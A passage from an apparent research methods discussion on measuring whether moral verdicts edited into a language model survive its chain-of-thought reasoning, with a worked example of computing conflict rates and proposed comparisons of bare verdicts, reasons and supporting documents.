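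People who don't know the model's verdict could score the stated principle by applying it to the case and choosing "permissible", "wrong" or "not settled". The principle "People should generally keep their promises" doesn't settle the promise case, so it wouldn't count as conflicting with either verdict. They could also read each chain of thought with its final answer removed and mark which verdict it supports.

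The score for each conflict is its rate after the edit minus its rate before. Suppose 90 of 100 edits produce the new verdict when the model answers without reasoning, and reasoning overturns 36 of those 90, or 40%. If reasoning also overturned the unedited model's verdict in 9 of the same 90 cases, or 10%, the edit accounts for an increase of 30 percentage points. The ten failed edits need a separate count because they produced no new verdict for reasoning to overturn.

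A model that called everything permissible would show few conflicts, so the contrast case is essential.

Researchers could run the test on a bare verdict, a verdict with a reason, and a set of documents that argue for the verdict. The results on facts suggest that the bare verdict would be the least stable when the model reasons. If adding a reason helped, researchers could then try a reason unrelated to the case. If that helped just as much, it would mean the model had only learned to follow its verdict with a justification.
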